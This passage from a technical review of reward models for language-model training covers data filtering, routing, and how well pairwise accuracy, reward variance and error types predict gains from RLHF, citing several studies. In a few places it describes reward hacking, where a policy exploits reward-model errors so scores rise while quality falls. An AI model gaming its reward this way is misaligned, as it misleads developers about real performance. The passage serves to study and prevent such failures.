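| 1.7B | Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7B | None | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6B | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6B | Shuffled | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6B | None | 3.202 | 74.2% |

Using correct means improved the selection by 0.095 to 0.122 points over the other versions, with a gain for every seed. The version without a mean term had the highest pairwise accuracy at both sizes, so a developer who relied on that metric would have chosen a worse filter. All three versions used settings tuned for regression with correct means, which may have slightly favoured that version.

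Random selection would have given 2.85, so the version without a mean term achieved more than three quarters of the improvement possible with correct means. Much of what a reward model learns from differences within prompts therefore carries over to comparisons between prompts, even though the loss doesn't require it.

A second experiment, on HelpSteer2 preference pairs, included Bradley-Terry training. At 1.7 billion parameters, regression with correct means clearly beat Bradley-Terry, by 0.180 points, when each reward model was used as a filter to select 30% of the HelpSteer pool. The two were close to interchangeable for best-of-n. When each picked the best of four responses to every prompt, the difference was only 0.016 points, with a 95% interval from −0.021 to 0.055.

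Training on ratings doesn't have to reduce pairwise accuracy. Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences for HelpSteer2 and trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each. Regression on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for ordinary Bradley-Terry training and 92.7% for a version that gave strong preferences more weight. Training on ratings and then on preferences reached up to 94.1%.

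### Does a better filter produce a better policy?

In a preliminary comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of preference pairs once by raw scores and once by centered scores, keeping 30% each time. The two selections shared fewer than half of their pairs. They then used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on each selection of 2,449 pairs. Neither policy was clearly better according to either of two judge models, with win rates of 51% and intervals that included 50%.

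This is weak evidence that the choice of filter doesn't matter. The trained policies won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model, so the training had little visible effect with either filter. In one version of the experiment, the judges gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for at most 27% of prompts. The test could easily have missed a modest difference between the filters.

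*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) provides more encouraging evidence for filtering in general. It trained a model to evaluate other models' responses, and compared training data selected by a reward model with random subsets of the same size. Filtering was highly effective for some datasets and less so for others. The comparison did not separate the prompt-level part of the score from the rest.

### One threshold for every prompt

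A fixed threshold requires more of a reward model than a fixed percentage does, because a given score must mean the same thing on new data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that accepted 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, the same thresholds accepted 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, the thresholds accepted 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models.

Accepting more responses may be right, since HelpSteer2's responses come from different models and may be better. But the share of accepted responses rated below 2 also rose, from 0.4–3.1% to 3.4–8.5%. A developer would need to recheck the threshold on each new dataset.

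Peng and colleagues designed WildReward partly for this use. They argue that one threshold should be able to reject unacceptable responses whatever the context. They sorted users' follow-up messages into four levels of satisfaction y, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and trained the reward model to predict the probability that y exceeds each of the lower three levels. The score is the expected level:

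r = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

This loss constrains each prompt's score level because the levels are the same for all prompts. WildReward's advantage in predicting user satisfaction did not carry over to HelpSteer's human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that its selection averaged 3.24, within the range of the other six reward models, and that centering lowered this average by 0.165 points.

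User reactions can also turn a prompt effect into a wrong preference between responses. People who make a dangerous request often complain when the model rightly refuses, so the complaint comes from the request rather than a flaw in the response. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels based on such complaints in a dataset of 186,000. Without the correction, the 4-billion-parameter WildReward learned to give refusals low scores and preferred them for only 28.5% of dangerous requests in one benchmark, compared with 90.4% with the correction.

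Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B with online DPO. For each prompt, the current policy wrote eight responses, and the highest- and lowest-scored ones formed a preference pair. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward and to 60.4 when ArmoRM chose the pairs. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the gain must come from WildReward's ranking within prompts rather than from a consistent score level across prompts.

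### Training on comparisons across prompts

Training on comparisons between prompts can also improve how a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models on 40,000 simulated comparisons for each of six language models. They compared either two responses to the same prompt or two prompt-response pairs drawn at random. An existing reward model labeled the comparisons in place of human annotators, with errors added more often when two scores were close. The new reward models then chose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Training across prompts produced better results, even though the prompt offset cancels in that choice.

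The proposed explanation is that random pairs differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes on them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the longer version of the paper, gives an example in which an annotator picks the better response with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the quality gap. If quality within each prompt is normally distributed with variance 1, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality also varies normally across prompts with variance 1, so that half of the total variance is between prompts, they label 72.5% of random pairs correctly.

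The difference between two prompts may decide a comparison across them, so more accurate labels are not always more informative about the responses. Comparing across prompts should therefore help most when responses to the same prompt are nearly equal in quality. To test this, Sun and colleagues scored ten responses per prompt. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts helped greatly. When they paired the best response with the worst, comparisons across prompts helped much less but did no obvious harm. Randomly chosen responses to one prompt were about as close in quality as the middle-ranked ones.

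The simulated annotator's error rate depended only on the quality gap. People may find it harder to compare a recipe with a legal summary than to compare two recipes, which would reduce the advantage.

### Routing prompts to models

A router sends each prompt to one of several language models, ideally the cheapest one that will answer it well. Hasanaliyev and colleagues predict each model's average reward from the prompt and choose the model i with the highest value of

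R̂ᵢ(x) − λkᵢ,

where R̂ᵢ(x) is the predicted reward, kᵢ is the model's cost and λ sets the importance of cost. An offset shared by all the models raises every predicted reward equally and does not change the choice. The earlier finding that a linear model can predict much of the variation in average scores therefore does not by itself show that routing will work, because part of that variation may be the offset. Routing needs accurate predictions of the differences between models.

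The method handles this well because it fits a separate linear model for each language model, using the same prompts and settings. Subtracting one language model's predicted reward from another's therefore gives the same prediction as fitting the method to the difference in rewards, where the offset has already cancelled. If a developer added a language model later and fitted its predictor on other prompts, errors in estimating the offset would no longer cancel exactly.

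Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested the router on 2,000 prompts with five language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It gave a better balance of reward and cost than sending every prompt to one model or choosing at random. Shuffling its decisions among the prompts kept the cost the same but made the results worse, so the router was using information about individual prompts. With two of the three reward models, it also beat a rule that sent each prompt to the best model for its category.

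The reward models' own scores were the measure of success, so these results do not show that users would prefer the answers. In a further test of 12,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, the router nearly matched the category rule without needing the categories.

Other routers work as a cascade, trying a cheap model first and moving to a more expensive one if the answer scores below a threshold. The prompt offset matters again here, because a prompt with a low offset would go to the expensive model even if the cheap model had already given the best possible answer.

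## Does accuracy within prompts predict the gain from RLHF?

Policy training can use only differences between responses to the same prompt, so accuracy within prompts should predict how much a policy gains from a reward model. In published experiments, this accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well. For reinforcement learning, it helps identify poor reward models but is much less reliable for choosing among decent ones.

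### Reward models with deliberate errors

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, an early controlled study, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Collecting human judgements on every response a policy might write would be impractical, so each reward model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of gold and tested models.

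The researchers measured each tested model's accuracy on RewardBench prompts and responses, using the gold model's scores to determine which response was better. They then optimised Llama 3 8B Instruct against each tested model, using either best-of-1,280 or PPO without a KL penalty. Their outcome measure was the rise in gold score divided by the rise from optimising against the gold model itself. For best-of-n, this ratio equals recovery.

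The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues still call the relation weak, because reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different outcomes.

Part of the scatter was unavoidable because accuracy is the same whichever of two reward models is the gold standard. If reward models A and B agree on 80% of pairs, each is 80% accurate when judged against the other. But optimising against A and measuring with B did not generally give the same outcome as the reverse, so accuracy could not fully predict the outcome.

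A moderate KL penalty seemed to make PPO more predictable. The rank correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. However, the correlation was 0.61 in the main experiment, which used the same reward models and no penalty, so variation between runs could explain much of this difference.

Testing on responses from the policy's own starting model did not clearly improve the prediction. With pairs from Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO. Pairs from three other language models gave 0.68 to 0.70 for best-of-n and 0.53 to 0.60 for PPO. The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one, while for PPO they compared a good response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further towards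 high-scoring responses, so the reward model's mistakes among good responses matter more.

They also calculated what to expect if a reward model's score were simply the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Each point gained in score would then bring d points of real improvement, where d is the variance of the gold score divided by the total variance. Wen and colleagues computed the relation between accuracy and d numerically, but it also has a simple form:

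d = cos²(π × accuracy).

An accuracy of 65% gives d = 0.21, 75% gives 0.50 and 85% gives 0.79. Reward models with the same accuracy would always have the same d. The best-of-n results included clear exceptions. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as n grew, while with another it eventually fell for nearly every tested model. Independent noise would slow improvement but not reverse it, so some of the errors must have been systematic.

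### Testing more than two responses per prompt

A pair of responses tests only one comparison, but best-of-n requires the reward model to score a good response above many others. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested five responses per prompt. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the outcome of optimisation. For measures that are themselves correlations, Wen and colleagues calculated a value for each prompt and then averaged the values.

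| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, all pairs among five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Pearson correlation, five responses | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Spearman correlation, five responses | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Recovery, best of five | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Calibration error, five responses | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Using five responses instead of two raised accuracy's correlation with the gain from RLHF by only 0.02 to 0.03. The clearest benefit was a steadier estimate. When the test was repeated with different samples, the result changed by about 0.04 to 0.05 with two responses and by less than 0.02 with five. Calibration error, which compares the size of score gaps with how often the reward model is right, had almost no value as a predictor of the gain.

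Five responses also require more labelling. When Wen and colleagues held the total number of responses fixed, adding responses per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. When they instead fixed the number of human comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped best-of-n, though the benefit soon shrank. The extra responses made little difference for PPO.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this idea. It covers 49 kinds of request, and GPT-4 rated responses from 14 language models on a five-point scale. Besides a pairwise test, it has a best-of-n test, in which the reward model must score a winning response above each of two or more losing responses. On helpfulness, for example, Starling-RM-34B scored 77% on the pairwise test but 60% on the best-of-n test.

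To check the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues had conventional reward models choose the best of five responses to prompts from other tests of ability and safety. The list test generally predicted the resulting ranking of reward models better than the pairwise test did, and RewardBench predicted it poorly. Part of the list test's advantage may arise because it and the outcome both require picking one response from several. The leaderboard has only eight conventional reward models, so the rank correlations are imprecise. Zhou and colleagues trained no policies, citing the cost and instability of reinforcement learning.

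Some evidence from mathematics suggests that comparing several responses also helps predict how well trained policies perform. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) introduced RewardMATH, which compares one correct solution with several incorrect ones. Reward models' scores on it correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while their scores on RewardBench correlated only weakly. But RewardMATH also made correct and incorrect solutions more alike, so the number of responses may not explain the whole difference.

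### Human votes on trained policies

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes as the outcome instead of another model's scores. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each of nine reward models, they built a set of preference pairs by matching the response it scored highest with a lower-scored one picked at random. They then trained the same starting model on each set with DPO, which produced nine policies that differed only in the reward model used to choose the pairs.

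Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these policies with one another and with three existing Llama models, without knowing which was which. Over six days, they cast 12,190 votes, which Frick and colleagues turned into Arena scores. The best of the nine policies scored 44 points higher than the worst, which means it would be expected to win about 56% of comparisons between the two.

The researchers also tested the reward models on 16,038 earlier Arena votes, in a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Their measures included pairwise accuracy and how closely each reward model's ranking of the 20 language models that wrote the responses matched the human ranking. The table combines their results for difficult prompts with the Arena scores of the trained policies.

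| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy, hard prompts | Rank correlation over 20 models, hard prompts | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
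| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |
| None (starting model) | | | 1178 |

On these figures, pairwise accuracy correlates with the Arena score at 0.71, while accuracy at ranking 20 models correlates at −0.05. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked the 20 models almost perfectly but chose the preferred response in only 56.6% of hard pairs. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out when a ranking combines many comparisons, but DPO trains on the individual pairs. In their project summary, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick and colleagues suggest using pairwise accuracy to choose a reward model for training and the model ranking to choose a judge for evaluation.

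Across all their measures, Frick and colleagues report a correlation of up to 0.77 between PPE and Arena scores. This rose to 0.80 when they emphasised each reward model's weakest categories. A policy may exploit a weakness in one area even if the reward model's average is high. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores of the nine policies.

These numbers depend heavily on a few reward models. Leaving out the two Athene models lowers the 0.71 to 0.28. A correlation of 0.77 over nine models also has a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers compared many measures before identifying the best ones. Some of the accuracy may also reflect response length, since a simple verbosity baseline reached 59.8% on the hard prompts and scored higher than three of the nine reward models.

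PPE has a second part that compares responses from the same language model. It contains 2,555 prompts in areas such as mathematics and coding, with 32 responses each and an automatic check of correctness. These comparisons resemble the choices in policy training more closely than the human votes do, but they predicted the Arena scores less well, probably because visitors to Chatbot Arena care about more than correctness. Among the correctness tests, mathematics was the best predictor.

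### Strong prediction for best-of-n, weak prediction for PPO

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict performance in both uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, they generated 16 responses per prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available model that had not yet gone through preference training. They used each of 113 reward models to select among the responses on seven tests covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Across the reward models, the average result on these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

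Benchmark scores also helped predict results within subjects. Scores on the mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding particularly well, while accuracy on factual questions had the highest correlation overall. Scores on Focus and Ties were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven tests directly measures those skills.

For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same starting model with each of 17 of the reward models. For each policy, they took the best checkpoint across several training settings and reported its average score on nine tests. Very low RewardBench 2 scores were somewhat predictive of poor results. But reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on that benchmark produced similarly good policies, about as good as a model trained with DPO on the same preference data. The DPO model scored 60.3, compared with 54.1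 for the starting model.

The exceptions were reward models that did not match the policy's training setup. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct scored higher on the benchmark than those built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, but often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Both starting models come from the same Llama base model and differ only in later training, so even a fairly small mismatch seemed to matter. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model rather than use the finished reward model.

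All four benchmarks predicted best-of-n performance well and PPO performance poorly, so using a different one would not have solved the problem. They also ranked the 17 reward models in nearly the same way. RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.97 with the original RewardBench, 0.96 with RM-Bench, and 0.89 with PPE's human votes.

### Similar accuracy but different policies

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write a verdict, often after explaining their reasoning. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had accuracies of 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human votes.

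Lai and colleagues used two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, each to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The policy received +1 when the reward model preferred its response to a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. But on outside tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

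The researchers then checked whether the reward models had chosen the right response for the right reason. For example, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply but cite its bullet points as the reason. Gemini 3 Pro wrote reference explanations from either the preference label or human reviewers' comments, then compared the reward models' explanations with them. On HelpSteer3, it judged that 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices had the wrong reasoning, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. People who repeated this check on 53 examples largely agreed with Gemini's judgments.

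Lai and colleagues define the fidelity score as the share of all comparisons in which the reward model makes the right choice with the right reasoning. Across seven reward models, this score predicted the policies' average performance far better than accuracy did. The first two columns of correlations below are theirs. The last two are calculated from their published results for the six models other than RRM-32B.

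| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Accuracy predicted the gain from RLHF poorly largely because of RRM-32B. Among the other six reward models, accuracy was a reasonable predictor, though fidelity was still better. The range of 0.22 to 0.38 is therefore a poor estimate of the usual relation between accuracy and gain. The failure still matters, because a developer choosing a reward model by accuracy would have had no warning of it.

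Two direct comparisons support the value of fidelity. Lai and colleagues trained reward models either to choose the right response or to choose it with the right reasoning. At 14 billion parameters, training on reasoning raised HelpSteer3 accuracy only from 75.5% to 76.3%, but it raised fidelity from 40.1% to 54.0% and the resulting policy's average score from 59.4 to 61.7. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy differed by only 0.2 points between the two methods, while the policy's average score rose from 57.6 to 59.7. Training the 8-billion-parameter reward model only on choices raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2%, yet the resulting policy was slightly worse than the one trained with the original reward model.

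### When the more accurate judge trains a worse policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing, where no program can check the answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes to decide which story was better. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained two kinds of smaller judges on its judgements. Thinking judges reason before giving a verdict, while Answer-Only judges give the verdict at once.

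Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than Answer-Only judges did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges for online DPO, with two stories per prompt. They had the gold judge compare the policies' stories throughout training and converted its judgments into Elo ratings, a scale like the Arena score. A positive number in the table means the policy trained by the Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak rating than the one trained by the thinking judge.

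| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-Only lead at peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-Only judges led in seven of the eight settings, and five of those leads were clearly above zero. The intervals cover uncertainty in the recorded comparisons but not variation between training runs.

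The same reversal appeared during the training of a single judge. The 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Accuracy was still relevant. Training either kind of judge greatly improved its accuracy, and the trained judges produced policies that peaked higher than those produced by the original models.

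It is less certain that people would prefer the Answer-Only policies. The gold judge is an Answer-Only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share preferences with the Answer-Only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best outputs in two settings, it chose the Answer-Only policy in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, it chose that policy in 17 of 40, although the gold judge had put it 135 points ahead. Despite that high rating, 94% of the policy's stories in this setting began with the same line.

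The two kinds of judge also differed in training, since the Answer-Only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts and the Thinking judges learned by reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a less accurate judge can train a policy with a higher gold rating, but because of this difference it doesn't show that reasoning is the cause.

### Comparing the designs

| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Outcome measure | Relation to accuracy |
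|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | Gold reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Gold reward model | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | Up to 0.77 or 0.80 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8 | Best-of-5 | Outside benchmarks | Generally positive |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Outside benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Outside benchmarks | Flat among decent reward models |
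| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Outside benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Raychev and colleagues | 10 trained judges | Online DPO | Gold judge | Less accurate kind usually better |

Several of these differences have little to do with how policies learn. A narrow range of accuracy lowers a correlation even if the underlying relation stays the same. If the full range gives a correlation r, and a smaller sample has only a fraction u of the original spread in accuracy, the expected correlation is

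r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²),

provided that the relation is linear and the scatter around it is constant. With r = 0.87 and u = ¼, r′ is 0.40. Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models had widely varying scores, whereas the seven in Lai and colleagues' analysis had HelpSteer3 accuracies between 72.9% and 76.3%. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose nine reward models that did well on RewardBench, which may help explain why RewardBench could not rank them. In a further test by Wen and colleagues, accuracy also predicted best-of-n results less well when the reward models had learned from different amounts of the same data, possibly because they were so similar.

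Small samples add to the uncertainty. A correlation of 0.37 over seven reward models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.53 to 0.88, which includes almost every other figure in the table. The correlation of 0.87 over 113 reward models has an interval from about 0.82 to 0.91.

But a narrow range cannot explain all of the results. Malik and colleagues' PPO results stayed flat over almost 19 points of RewardBench 2 score, and mismatched reward models did worse despite higher scores. Raychev and colleagues observed a reversal, which a narrow range alone probably would not produce so consistently.

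The results also depend on the gold standard. Wen and colleagues' ten reward models share a starting model and most of their training data, so they probably share some biases. If all of them overrate long answers, a policy that writes longer answers also scores higher under the gold model. Such experiments measure the harm from differences between reward models but can miss the harm from mistakes they share. Human votes avoid this problem, but they cost so much that Frick and colleagues could test only nine policies.

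Results can also depend on when training stops. Malik and colleagues report each policy's best checkpoint, so their results don't show any later decline. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, policies trained by Answer-Only judges lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for those trained by Thinking judges. One policy trained by a Thinking judge peaked at 803 but finished at 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training, so the trained judge ranks higher if policies are compared at their peak but lower if they are compared at the end. Picking the peak also requires a measure of quality other than the reward being optimised, which a developer may not have.

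The studies justify using accuracy within prompts to choose a reward model for best-of-n, especially when the test resembles the prompts and the candidates differ clearly in accuracy. For reinforcement learning, they justify rejecting reward models with very low accuracy, but not choosing one because it scores a few points higher. The weak results for personalized reward models fit this pattern. Proposed explanations for it include reward variance, a few especially harmful errors, and changes in the policy's responses during training.

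### Have researchers compared within-prompt and pooled metrics?

None of these studies compared a within-prompt metric with an ordinary pooled one on the same reward models. Wen and colleagues calculated every correlation measure within prompts before averaging. The model rankings in PPE combine many prompts, but each vote compares two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt offset cancels there too. The failure of these rankings to predict Arena scores is therefore not evidence about pooled correlation.

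PPE's AUC comes closest to the missing comparison. Frick and colleagues calculated it over correct and incorrect responses to different prompts, and it predicted the Arena scores better than most other correctness measures. But they first rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1, which removes the prompt offset. An AUC based on the original scores would have provided the comparison.

Landesberg's five additional judges allow such a comparison for best-of-four, but not for trained policies. Across them, recovery correlates at 0.98 with the within-prompt correlation and 0.97 with the pooled one. Ranking the five judges by pooled correlation gives the same order as ranking them by recovery, because judges that agreed with the labels across prompts also tended to agree with them within prompts.

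The two metrics would rank reward models differently if some models had prompt offsets that closely matched the labels and others did not. Training a policy on each of these models would show which metric better predicts the gain from RLHF.

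## Why do equally accurate reward models produce different policies?

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, which comparisons it gets wrong, or whether the policy would ever generate responses like those in the test. Each of these could explain why equally accurate reward models can produce different policies. Experiments support all three explanations, but few separate one from the others.

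### Small score gaps slow training

The size of a policy gradient update depends on the gaps between scores, while accuracy depends only on their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study these gaps through the reward variance, which for one prompt equals

Var[ r(x, y) ] = ½ E[ (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))² ],

where y and y′ are two independent samples from the policy. A prompt offset cancels in the difference, so reward variance measures only within-prompt variation.

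In an invented example, two reward models rank three responses in the same order and use the same range of scores. The policy writes good and weak answers equally often and almost never writes gibberish. The last row assumes one trainable parameter and no KL penalty, as in the earlier two-response example.

| | Starting policy | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
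| Weak answer | 50% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gibberish | Almost 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Reward variance | | 0.0625 | 0.000625 |
| Average first update | | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| Steps × learning rate until 90% of answers are good | | 27 | 266 |

Reward models A and B are both 100% accurate, but training a policy with B takes ten times as long. Almost all of B's reward range separates gibberish from real answers, which doesn't help train a policy that never writes gibberish. A KL penalty also limits how far the policy improves. With β = 0.25, the optimal policy gives the good answer 88% of the time under A and 55% under B.

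Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance always slows training of this kind. Let V be the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The time T until the average reward for a prompt rises by a fixed amount satisfies

T ≥ C · V^(−1/3).

The constant C depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its parameters. It does not depend on the reward model's accuracy, and the bound applies to true quality as well as the reward model's own score. The proof uses an earlier result that low variance makes the gradient small. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training began, so Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too. In the example, B's variance is a hundredth of A's, which makes its lower bound 4.6 times as large.

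A second theorem covers a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate one scores a single good response far above everything else and can rank all the others in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy could be as low as 0.2%. These are extreme cases and don't show how often real reward models behave this way. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response, however small the differences in reward are. This may be one reason accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

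The theory assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and it does not cover algorithms that rescale the scores for each prompt. GRPO, for example, divides by the spread of scores within each group, which would give A and B almost the same updates. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes a problem with this division for image reward models, which score all images for one prompt almost equally. The policy optimizes for trivial differences, so scores keep rising while image quality falls.

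### Testing reward variance

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with RLOO and used ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs from the policy itself and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other language models. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

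| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version of ArmoRM raised the ground truth score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the imperfect reward models stopped raising the ground truth score sooner, and the score sometimes fell.

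Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in ground truth score after one epoch. For accuracy on the policy's own responses, the correlation was −0.28. An average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

ArmoRM and its compressed version rank every pair identically, so comparing them isolates the effect of gap size. The five trained reward models fall in exactly the same order whether ranked by reward variance or by accuracy on the policy's responses, so either could explain their results. The negative correlation for accuracy depends on including the compressed model, which was built to be accurate but to train policies slowly.

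In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. Because it was also inaccurate, the ground truth score did not rise as much. High variance helps a policy raise the reward model's score quickly, but accuracy determines whether a higher score means better responses.

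Some developers already use reward variance to choose prompts, rather than to choose reward models. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance, or drop prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves.

### Some errors do more harm than others

Accuracy gives every wrong comparison the same weight. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors matter for a policy gradient. In the simplest version of their theory, each response has its own logit, the number that determines its probability. During training, a response's logit changes at the rate

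π(y) × ( r(y) − average score ).

A likely response with a fairly good score can therefore get a stronger push than a rare response with the best score. This leads to five kinds of error:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A wrong score below the policy's average, for any response except the best | Benign, because the policy moves away from the response anyway |
| A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes | Benign, because the response hardly affects the updates |
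| Too low a score for a mediocre response that is likelier than the best one | Beneficial, because the policy does not get stuck on it |
| A higher score for a poor response than for the best one | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |
| An above-average score for a poor response that is likelier than the best one | Harmful, because the policy can get stuck on it |

One simulation shows how an error can help. The best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. The policy starts with a 5% probability of giving the best response, 50% for the mediocre one and 15% for each bad one, so the average reward is 0. The push on a response's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best response and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the mediocre one. The best response therefore becomes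 less likely at first, and the policy stalls on the mediocre one.

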